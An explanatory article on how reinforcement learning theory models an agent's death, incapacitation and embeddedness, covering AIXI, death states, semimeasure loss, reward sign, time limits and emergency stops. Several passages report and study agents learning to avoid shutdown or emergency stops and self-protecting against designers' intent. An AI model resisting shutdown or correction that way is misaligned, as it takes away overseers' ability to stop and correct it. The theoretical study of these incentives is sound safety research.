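# How reinforcement learning theory models an agent's death, incapacitation and embeddedness

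## Why the standard model has no place for an agent's death

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can learn to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and robots, and theorists use it as a general mathematical model of an agent that pursues a goal. In most of that mathematics, the agent is outside the world it acts on, and nothing that happens in the world can stop it. But real machines run out of power and break, and people switch them off or rewrite their code. Since about 2011, a small group of theorists has tried to model such events in several ways. The choice of model can affect whether the resulting agent protects itself, lets people shut it down, or takes fatal risks.

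### Actions, rewards and value

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the basic definitions in a very general form. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Then step $t+1$ begins. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations might be camera and sensor data, and the reward might come from a human supervisor. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts up to a given time. A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment likewise takes a history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible percept.

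The agent's aim is to collect reward over the long run. Adding up rewards forever can produce an infinite total, so theorists count later rewards for less. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h_{<t}$, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big].$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the weight on the reward at step $k$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 too. The usual choice is geometric discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same discount factor.

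With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, or a value of 1 after the division. The first three steps contribute 2.71 of the 10. The formula includes the other 7.29 on the assumption that the later steps will happen. How far ahead the agent looks depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight, while at 0.99 it takes 459 steps to reach the same share.

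Much of the field works with a restricted kind of environment called a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation, called the state, and the current action. Most Atari 2600 games fit this description if the last four screen images are treated as one observation. Everyday life mostly does not fit it. Leike gives the example of a shopper who has to remember what is missing at home because nothing in the supermarket shows it. In his general setting, the next percept may depend on the entire history.

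In an MDP, a theorist can represent the agent's death by adding one more state to the existing list. A model based on histories has no ready-made list of states, because histories only grow longer and never repeat. The theorist must then define a death state indirectly, by what the agent receives from that point on.

### AIXI

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes the general setting to its limit. It starts without knowing which environment it faces. It gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight for shorter programs, and follows the policy that has the highest value under the weighted mixture. If $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) stands for that mixture, AIXI is the policy $\pi$ that maximises $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes out a simple version, without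 discounting, in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be generating the agent's world, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches the percepts in question, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A ten-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step $k$ to the last step $m$. To their left, the formula alternates between picking the best action and averaging over the percepts that might follow, up to step $m$. AIXI learns by eliminating each program as soon as its output conflicts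 with what the agent has seen.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. It need not earn the most reward in any particular environment. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly. Leike also shows that an unlucky choice of weights makes AIXI behave very badly, and he recommends treating it as an ideal rather than a blueprint.

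Hutter defined AIXI completely, so questions about its death have mathematical answers, at least in principle. In 2012 he listed several of these questions and mostly guessed at the answers. He thought AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever afterwards, and probably wouldn't if it expected minimal reward. He left open whether such an agent could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in.

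### How the definitions make the agent immortal

Hutter's formula ends at a last step $m$, and he describes AIXI as planning right up to its death. But $m$ is a constant chosen by whoever writes down the formula, and the discounted version has no last step. In both versions, the agent's actions have no effect on how long it keeps acting.

The standard model has no place for an agent's death because of how it defines an agent. Leike usually treats the agent and its policy as the same thing, which makes the agent a mathematical function, and no event in the environment can damage a function. Something still has to compute the function's output, but the standard model places this computation outside the environment. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring called the traditional agent immortal for this reason, and because its resources do not depend on the environment's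 resources.

Nothing in the environment can rewrite the policy either. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make this point about the original AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI adapts its actions to what it perceives, but it does so by a fixed rule. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

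In the usual loop, another percept also arrives after every action. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls agents defined in this way "eternal" and considers what happens when someone switches one off for repairs. The steps count interactions, not hours, so none pass while the machine is off. When it restarts, its history shows a jump. After enough jumps, the agent could work out that it has had gaps, much as a person recovering from a coma does. It cannot work out from past experience that a gap might be permanent, since a permanent gap leaves no later history in which to notice it. A designer could teach the agent to avoid suspensions by sending a very low reward after each one, but the agent could lose a lot in learning this way, and the method works only if the agent comes back.

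Games and simulations hide the problem because they reset. A program that loses an Atari game starts the same game again, so, as Leike points out, it has no strong reason to be careful. The "terminal states" in textbooks usually mark only the end of one attempt before the next. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reserves "mortal" for agents that face terminal states with no continuation and no reset from outside.

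### Dualistic and embedded agents

Leike calls the standard picture the dualistic model. In it, the agent is separate from its environment, affects it only through actions, and is affected by it only through percepts. This is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, which helps explain why the model is so common in AI research, but it is often false for a machine in the physical world.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, imagine the result of each possible input, and pick the one that leads to the most reward, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that world, so it is unclear what it means to compare the action she will take with those she won't. She is smaller than her world,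 so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can alter herself and other things can alter her. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning an agent whose code, memory or computation is part of the environment and can be changed by it.

AIXI cannot consider the hypothesis that it is part of its environment, as Emmy is. Every hypothesis it considers is computable and AIXI is not, so no hypothesis contains AIXI, as Genewein and colleagues explain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the same obstacle when the environment contains a second AIXI, because the true environment is then not among the possibilities that the first one considers.

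AIXI can learn that rewards stop after a certain action, because its hypotheses include programs in which pressing a red button yields zero reward from then on. But no hypothesis includes the machine that computes AIXI's next action. AIXI can therefore predict bad percepts, but it cannot attribute them to damage to its own computer.

### Traps and ergodic environments

A dualistic agent can still ruin its prospects by entering a trap, a set of situations from which it can never get back to the others. An empty room behind a one-way door is a trap, and so is a deep pit.

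Theorists often rule out traps by assumption, using conditions of different strength. In Leike's definition, an environment is ergodic if, under every policy, the expected time to get from any state to any other is finite. It is weakly communicating if, for each pair of states, at least one policy makes that time finite. Two rooms joined by an open door are weakly communicating but not ergodic in this strict sense, because an agent that always stays put never reaches the second room. In looser usage, an ergodic environment is one without traps, where the agent can undo every mistake.

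Algorithms for MDPs typically need this assumption because they rely on visiting every state several times, or even infinitely often, and learn that a state is bad by going there. A robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing, because the fall can destroy it. Leike's general setting and AIXI both drop the assumption, so the theory can model traps. But a trap need not be a death. A robot stuck at the bottom of a pit still receives camera images and chooses how to turn its wheels, so the loop of action and percept continues.

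### Four places to put an agent's end

Suppose a technician permanently shuts down a warehouse robot. Theorists have found four places in the mathematics that could represent this kind of event.

One way to model an agent's death is as a state that the agent enters and never leaves. From then on, the environment sends the same percept, with the same reward, at every step, so the interaction loop formally continues. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines a death state of this kind and also gives a second definition, in which the loop actually stops. The second definition represents death as missing probability. If the agent has a 97% chance of receiving another percept, the probabilities of all the possible next percepts add up to 0.97, and the missing 0.03 is its chance of dying at that step. AIXI's mixture already has such gaps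 because Hutter built it from semimeasures, which are probability assignments that may add up to less than 1.

In Orseau and Ring's earlier work, the environment can read and change the agent's program, so shutting down a robot amounts to replacing its program with one that does nothing. The loop between agent and environment can continue with the new program. In their later work, the environment also computes the agent.

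Finally, an agent's end can be a loss of influence over events. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* describes death as a region of states where the agent's capacity to act, to recover or to affect the future falls to zero, even if an outsider could later restore some of its parts. By that standard, a robot whose camera still works but whose commands will never again reach anything is dead, just like the unplugged one.

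All four descriptions can fit the same event, such as unplugging the agent, but they produce different agents because these agents act on value and each description changes the value formula differently. A death state requires someone to choose a reward for being dead. With missing probability, there is no such reward to choose, so the agent's attitude to death depends on how the formula treats the percepts that never come. If the end is a change of code, the designer must decide whether to count the success of whatever program is now running or only that of the original. An agent that has lost its influence may keep receiving good or bad rewards that it can no longer affect.

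No time steps pass for an eternal agent while it is suspended, so it loses nothing simply by being off and has no reason on that account to resist being switched off. But the same assumption gives it no reason to avoid permanent destruction. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may behave in very risky ways if it does not recognise that something outside might alter its computer or memory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns instead that an agent that takes its own vulnerability into account will protect itself in ways its designers never intended, because damage would leave it less able to achieve its goal. Both warnings could be right, since they concern agents that model themselves differently. A designer who makes an agent less reckless by teaching it that it can be damaged may therefore end up with one that resists being switched off.

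## Death as a final state that pays zero

The simplest way to model an agent's death began as a notational convenience. Many training tasks come in episodes, such as a game that ends when someone wins or a walking robot's attempt that ends when it falls. An episode has a finite list of rewards, but the value formula adds up an infinite one. To apply the formula to episodes, textbooks treat the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward at every step. The rewards 1, 1, 1 become the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, and the total is still 3.

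The final state's reward is set to zero to make the sums agree, not to reflect how bad it is for a robot to fall. But an agent that maximises value will compare those zeros with the rewards it could get by continuing. It will prefer to continue if living gives more than zero reward on average, and to end if living gives less. The same holds when death is modelled as missing probability, which Martin and colleagues proved equivalent to a death state with zero reward.

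### The discount factor as a chance of survival

The zero-reward state also gives discounting a second meaning. Suppose an agent adds up its rewards without any discount, but at every step it has a 10% chance of dropping into the absorbing state, whatever it does. Its chance of still being active after $k$ steps is $0.9^k$, so a reward $k$ steps away is worth $0.9^k$ of its face value on average. A discount factor of 0.9 has exactly the same effect. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the general identity. If the lifetime $T$ is random, with a chance $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, then

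$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The expected lifetime is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 10 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 steps when it is 0.99. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) works in the other direction, deriving a discount factor for industrial equipment from how long the process is likely to last. If a controller acts once an hour on a process that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, the discount factor is about 0.999998. The common choice of 0.99 would give that process an expected lifetime of about four days.

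*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that an agent with a particular kind of uncertainty about a constant death rate should discount hyperbolically, which means that each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by a smaller proportion than the step before.

This reading of the discount factor works only if the agent's actions don't affect when it dies. Dewanto and Gallagher's examples include engine failure and someone shutting down a robot, and they note that the model may be inaccurate when the ending depends on the agent's state or actions. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has no reason to guard against the 10% chance of death at each step, because nothing it does can change that chance. The chance only makes it give less weight to later rewards. Modeling a danger that the agent can accept or avoid requires a death state whose probability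 depends on the agent's action.

### The price of a risk

Suppose that an agent normally receives a reward $r$ at each step. Once only, it can take a risky action that pays $b$ instead and kills it with probability $p$. Let $V$ be the value of living on, here as a plain discounted sum without the division by $\Gamma_t$, and let $D$ be the value of being dead. The safe action is worth $r+\gamma V$. The risky one is worth $b+\gamma[(1-p)V+pD]$. Subtracting one from the other shows that the risk is worth taking when

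$$b-r>p\,\gamma\,(V-D).$$

The right-hand side is the smallest extra reward that would make up for the risk. With $r=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $p=0.1$ and a death state that gives zero reward, $V$ is 10 and this extra reward is $0.1\times0.9\times10=0.9$. The agent takes the risk if the action's reward is more than 1.9. The threshold is the same if the agent gets the same offer at every step. An agent that always accepts 1.9 has a combined discount and survival factor of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, so its expected return is $1.9/(1-0.81)=10$, the same as for an agent that always refuses.

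If we subtract 2 from every reward the agent receives while alive, the ordinary reward becomes −1 and the reward for the risky action becomes $b-2$, so the gap between them is unchanged. But $V$ falls to −10 while $D$ stays at zero, so the minimum extra reward the agent needs to take the risky action becomes −0.9. The agent will now give up as much as 0.9 in reward for a 10% chance of dying.

| Reward per step while alive | Reward per step while dead | $V$ | $D$ | Price of a 10% risk |
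|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.9 |
| −1 | −2 | −10 | −20 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the designer has subtracted 2 from the death state's reward as well, which restores the original price because only the difference $V-D$ matters. A more patient agent reacts more strongly in both directions. At a discount factor of 0.99, the price in the first row rises to 9.9 and the price in the third falls to −9.9.

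### When a constant makes a difference

Adding a constant to all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent cannot affect how many times it receives the constant. This is true of episodes with a fixed length and of tasks that never end, where a constant $c$ adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state. It is also true if the agent keeps receiving the constant after death. If the agent can hasten or delay its death and receives nothing afterwards, the constant becomes a reward for staying alive if it is positive and a penalty if it is negative.

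A theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning, gives the exact correction. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ leave the best policy unchanged, where the agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$ and the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. When episodes can end, the result needs a further condition, usually that the potential is zero at every terminal state, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

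Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. If the terminal state's potential is zero instead, the shift on the last transition must be $c/(1-\gamma)$. For $c=-2$ and $\gamma=0.9$ that is −20, the discounted total of the −2s the agent would have received from then on. A designer who leaves out this final term has changed the task, and Müller and Kudenko warn that the best policy may change too.

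Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large the effect is. In their model, each action has its own probability of letting the process continue, and rewards count only while it does. Write $J$ for the value multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Adding a constant $\kappa$ to every reward then gives

$$J(r+\kappa)=J(r)+\kappa\cdot\Pr(\text{survival}),$$

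where the last term is the probability of surviving until a random time set by the discount factor. A positive constant therefore favours policies that survive longer, and a negative one favours policies that die sooner.

Designers can add such a bonus unintentionally. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. Adding a constant to the rewards can also affect what an agent learns in practice, even when it doesn't change the best policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) tested a range of these shifts on agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. In a common implementation of PPO, updates to the value estimates and to the policy share a limit on their size, so the shift can interfere with learning. After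 the researchers separated the two updates and retuned the settings, whether the rewards were positive or negative was no longer the main factor in performance.

### Penalties for death and limits on its probability

Some designers assign a nonzero reward when an agent fails. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists the rewards that three simulated robots receive on the step that ends an episode in failure. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, receives −1, and the four-legged Go1 receives zero. Ant still receives its full bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus penalties for its movements.

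A large penalty for death makes $D$ very negative and increases the extra reward the agent needs to accept any given risk. If $D$ is −1,000 in the first example, the extra reward needed for a 10% risk rises from 0.9 to about 91. The agent will still accept a 0.1% risk for one extra unit of reward. Any finite penalty leaves some risk small enough to be worth taking, because the penalty only changes how much reward offsets a given chance of death.

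In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) examine how large the penalty for an unsafe final state must be. Their first example is a chain of four states in which each move gives a reward of −1. An unsafe final state is one move from the start and the goal is two moves away, so the best policy is to go straight to the unsafe state, for a total of −1 instead of −2. Any penalty above 2 for the unsafe state reverses the choice. They then prove that a finite penalty is enough to minimise the probability of an unsafe ending in a broad class of tasks without discounting. The required penalty grows with the longest time the agent might take to finish, because dying early then avoids more negative reward. It also grows as the agent's actions have less influence on whether it ends safely. In a grid world where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones, larger penalties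 for stepping into lava made learning slower.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in systems without randomness, some finite penalty for failure always makes the best controller avoid failure wherever it is avoidable. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory. But failure can become unavoidable long before it happens, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a distant wall. If the crash comes 20 steps after the last chance to avoid it, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the penalty to 12% of its full size when the agent makes that choice. Agents that discount the future heavily therefore need very large penalties.

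A designer can also set a limit on the probability of death and have the agent maximise reward within it. The usual method for such problems gives the survival requirement a weight $\eta$. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $\eta$, solving the problem is the same as adding $\eta$ to every reward the agent receives while it survives. With a limit, however, the designer chooses a probability, and the algorithm can adjust $\eta$ until the agent meets it. The limit does not in itself make survival attractive. If living earns less reward than dying and the limit is 5%, the agent has a reason to die with the full 5% probability.

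Milosevic and colleagues applied the idea to simulated human bodies that learn to walk. When a body exceeded limits on speed, ground force or joint torque, the algorithm reduced the weight of all later rewards, as if the body might have died, but the simulation continued. The reward was 1 minus the effort spent, and the constant 1 was enough incentive to survive without further adjustment. On a body with 90 muscles, the method reached its most realistic gait after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for an earlier method whose best gait was about as realistic. Some rewards in a separate set of safety tasks were negative, so the researchers added a positive constant during training. They stress that the method discourages dangerous actions without ruling any out, and that the survival probability is an average over a random stretch of time.

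The reward for ending an episode also matters when the agent decides when to stop. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model that produces an image, then checks and edits it over several rounds until it declares the image done. In one version, the model received a penalty of 0.5 for declaring a wrong image done and no bonus for declaring a correct one done. The other version added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one. This made stopping worthwhile as soon as the image was as likely to be right as wrong. Stopping early on a wrong image accounted for 112 of the model's 116 failures, and accuracy fell from 82% to 79%.

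### Survival bias in imitation learning

In the cases so far, a person chose the rewards and could check their sign. In adversarial imitation learning, the rewards come from a second program, the discriminator, which learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the learner's. The learner earns reward for behaviour that resembles the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that popular versions of the method have a hidden bias for or against survival.

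Let $q$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. One common reward, $-\log(1-q)$, is never negative, and another, $\log q$, is never positive. Both are used with zero reward in the absorbing state, so the learner gains reward for every extra step under the first and loses it under the second, whatever the expert was doing.

Their smallest example has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A learner can instead return from the middle to the start once before going through the middle to the goal. With the first kind of reward and a perfectly trained discriminator, moving from start to middle gives a reward of about 0.3, moving from middle to goal gives about 0.477, and going back gives almost nothing because the expert never does it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total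 is about 0.77 for the direct route and 1.06 for the detour, so the learner gets more reward for the detour than for copying the expert.

The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always returned 0.5, which gave the robot a constant positive reward for each step it stayed up. Without any demonstrations, the robot scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than a program trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Part of the success of imitation learning on this task may therefore come from the sign of the reward.

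The same reward failed in two tasks where speed mattered. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another, and every extra step counted against it. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the learner did not pick up the behaviour. A third kind of reward can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy behaviour and gives it mostly negative rewards, so the learner often ends the episode early to avoid more of them.

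The researchers marked absorbing states with an extra input and had the discriminator learn a reward for them, as it did for other states, instead of fixing the death state's reward at zero. The algorithm now estimates the $D$ in the risk formula from the demonstrations. Endings get a higher reward if the expert finishes quickly, because they look like expert behaviour, but the reward goes down if the expert never falls, because only the learner's data then contain falls. With this change, the arm quickly learned from the same kind of demonstrations.

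### Time limits and real endings

Training programs also stop episodes for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, a program might reset a simulated robot after 1,000 steps to give it more varied experience. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms often wrongly treat this reset as a death.

Treating a time limit as a real ending causes errors when the program updates its value estimates. After a step that gives reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, many algorithms move their estimate for the previous state towards $r+\gamma\hat v(s')$, where $\hat v(s')$ is the current estimate for $s'$. At a real ending, the correct target is $r$ alone, because nothing follows. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.9. Every state then has a value of 10, so the correct target is always $1+0.9\times10=10$.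 If the program treats the time limit as an ending, the target on the last step is 1. The same state then receives different targets depending only on when the robot visits it, and its estimate ends up between them.

If the time limit exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend using the full target when the limit is reached and $r$ alone only at real endings. With this correction, a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

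If the time limit is a real part of the task, they recommend telling the agent how much time remains. Knowing this can make the agent more reckless towards the end. In one example, an agent can wait in a safe state for zero reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 at once and −1 at every step afterwards. The best policy is to wait until the last moment and then jump, but an agent that doesn't know the time remaining does best by never jumping. Hopper, told the time remaining in a 300-step task, learned to throw itself forward just before the end, because this gained distance and the task ended before the fall could reduce its reward. In the risk formula, $V$ shrinks as time runs out, and so does the expected loss from taking a risk.

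Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied robots whose human supervisor can press an emergency stop. They took a partly competent policy for a simulated lunar lander and trained it further with no reward or penalty for being stopped. This training should have left the policy unchanged. But when the program recorded each stop as a terminal state, the policy learned to avoid being stopped, and its landing success rate collapsed. Losing all later reward was enough to cause this, as it would be for any agent that expects positive total reward from continuing and treats shutdown as terminal.

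Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat an emergency stop like a time limit. The episode ends, but the update still includes the estimated value of continuing, so the only penalty for a stop is the one the designer explicitly sets. This suits a robot that someone will restart. If the stop is permanent, the update counts rewards that the agent will never receive. Treating a crash the same way would remove most of the agent's reason to avoid crashing.

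## Death as missing probability in AIXI

In the models discussed so far, the designer specifies the agent's end explicitly, as a final state or a time limit. In AIXI's mixture of environments, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than one, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. The shortfall arises because some computer programs stop producing output, and it originally had nothing to do with death.

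### Programs that stop producing output

AIXI's mixture is based on a method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In this method, a universal computer runs a program made of random bits, and $M(x)$ is the probability that the computer's output begins with the string $x$. Short programs get more weight, as in AIXI, because random bits are more likely to produce them. AIXI uses a version in which the programs also receive the agent's actions as input.

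Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, because they halt or loop forever. Suppose the programs whose output begins with 01 have a total probability of 0.10. Of this, 0.06 belongs to programs that print 0 next, 0.03 to programs that print 1 next, and 0.01 to programs that print nothing more. After 01, the predictor therefore gives a 60% probability to 0 and 30% to 1, and the other 10% is missing.

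A function with gaps of this kind is a semimeasure. Its value for the empty string is at most 1, and for every string $x$ it satisfies

$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{a}\nu(xa),$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. An ordinary probability measure is the special case with equality throughout. For an agent that has seen the history $h_{<t}$ and takes the action $a_t$, the semimeasure loss is the probability missing from the next percept:

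$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

No algorithm can carry out the obvious repair, which is to discard every program that eventually stops printing for good. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print another bit on the next one, and deciding in general whether a program will print again is a form of the halting problem, which no computer can solve.

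A cleverer construction would not help either. Solomonoff's guarantee that his predictor learns any computable pattern rests on dominance, which means that for each computable probability measure there is a fixed fraction, say a millionth, such that the predictor gives every string at least that fraction of the probability the measure gives it. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) proves that no function with this property can be computed to any desired accuracy. Solomonoff's $M$ can have the property because it meets only a weaker standard. A computer can approximate it from below, with estimates that never fall and that approach the true value, but cannot determine how far an estimate still is from that value.

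If a proper probability measure can be approximated from below, it can also be computed to any accuracy. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to exactly 1, so lower bounds on all the others give an upper bound on each one. The theorem rules out computing a universal predictor to any accuracy. So if a predictor is both universal and approximable from below, its probabilities must add up to less than 1 for some string lengths.

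Theorists can still close the gaps by giving up approximation from below. Solomonoff normalisation rescales the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(a\mid x)=\frac{\nu(xa)}{\sum_b \nu(xb)}.$$

Normalising turns the example's 60% and 30% into two thirds and one third. A computer can still approximate the normalised predictor with estimates that converge, but they may rise and fall along the way. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) note in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that other normalisations exist, though they find this one the most attractive. Most researchers have kept the unnormalised version because it is technically more convenient.

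### A missing percept as death

Martin and colleagues define death at step $t$ as the environment returning no percept $e_t$. The policy then has no input, so the agent takes no further actions. The probability of dying at step $t$ is the semimeasure loss of the true environment at that step. This definition can represent any pattern of risk, because for every sequence of death probabilities, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses.

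"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" compares death as missing probability with a death state. An agent is in a death state if, whatever it does, it receives a special death percept with probability 1 at every later step. A percept consists of an observation and a reward, and only the reward in the death percept makes a difference.

An environment might contain a death state and also have missing probability, which looks like two separate ways to die. To connect them, Martin and colleagues take any environment $\mu$ and build a matching environment $\mu'$ with a death state:

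- They add a new percept, the death percept, with a reward of zero.
- All the old percepts keep their probabilities.
- The death percept gets the probability that was missing.
- Once the death percept has appeared, it repeats forever.

If $\mu$ assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the two possible percepts, then $\mu'$ keeps those probabilities and assigns the missing 0.2 to the death percept, so the total is 1.

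Their Theorem 5 states that every policy has the same value in $\mu$ and $\mu'$. A policy's value is a sum over all future steps and all the percept sequences that might lead up to them, with each reward multiplied by its discount and its probability. In $\mu'$, a sequence that ends in the death percept adds nothing to the sum, because its reward at that step is zero. Every other sequence has the same probability and reward in $\mu$, so the two sums are equal.

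An agent that maximises value will therefore behave identically in both environments. It acts as if being dead gave a reward of zero, although the model does not specify any reward for death. Martin and colleagues add that such an agent can account for the risk of death without explicitly representing death.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same device for a purpose other than modelling reward. It adds an endlessly repeating blank symbol to any sequence that breaks off, which turns each semimeasure into a proper measure. The paper can then extend a classic theorem about learning, originally stated for measures, to semimeasures.

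### Whether rewards before death count

Theorem 5 depends on how the value formula treats an agent that earns rewards and then dies. Martin and colleagues weight each reward by the probability of receiving it. Hutter's older definition for agents without a last step instead adds up the rewards through step $m$, multiplies the total by the probability that the history reaches step $m$, and takes the limit as $m$ goes to infinity.

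In a proper measure, the two formulas give the same values. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that the values can differ greatly in a semimeasure, because the older formula counts only the rewards in histories that never end. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The older formula assigns the first action a value of zero, because every history that begins with it ends. The agent therefore chooses the second action and receives 0.01 instead of 1.

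Leike and Hutter declined to enter what they called a philosophical debate over whether an environment can end. They preferred the newer formula, which they called recursive, mainly because it is easier to compute. It has become standard for this kind of agent.

### Certain death and the sign of the rewards

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about how an agent that knows its true environment from the start treats certain death. They assume that in every situation at least one action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent may have nothing to decide.

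By Theorem 7, if rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If no percept can follow an action, every term in that action's value has probability zero, so the action is worth zero. Some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because rewards are never negative, so the agent prefers that action.

Theorem 8 covers bounded rewards that are all negative. If any available action leads to certain, immediate death, the agent takes such an action, because its value is zero and every action that might let the agent live has a negative value.

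Missing probability gives death an implicit reward of 0, so if rewards run from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death, and if they run from −1 to 0, no outcome is better. To shift the death reward along with the others, a designer would first have to add a death state to the model. Martin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward range controls how strongly the agent preserves itself, and that designers might use it as a safety measure.

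Neither theorem covers an action that is only likely to be fatal. A small example shows how much this leaves open.

### The perilous environment

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment in which the agent has the same two actions at every step. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2. The discount weight at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$, so the weights add up to 1.

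An agent that always chooses action 1 gets a value of 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its reward at step $t$ only if it has survived $t$ risks, including the one it has just taken. The probability of that is also $2^{-t}$, so its value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The safe policy has the higher value because the reward is part of the percept, and an agent that dies never receives that percept. If the environment gave the reward before ending, the risky policy would be worth 4/3, more than the safe one.

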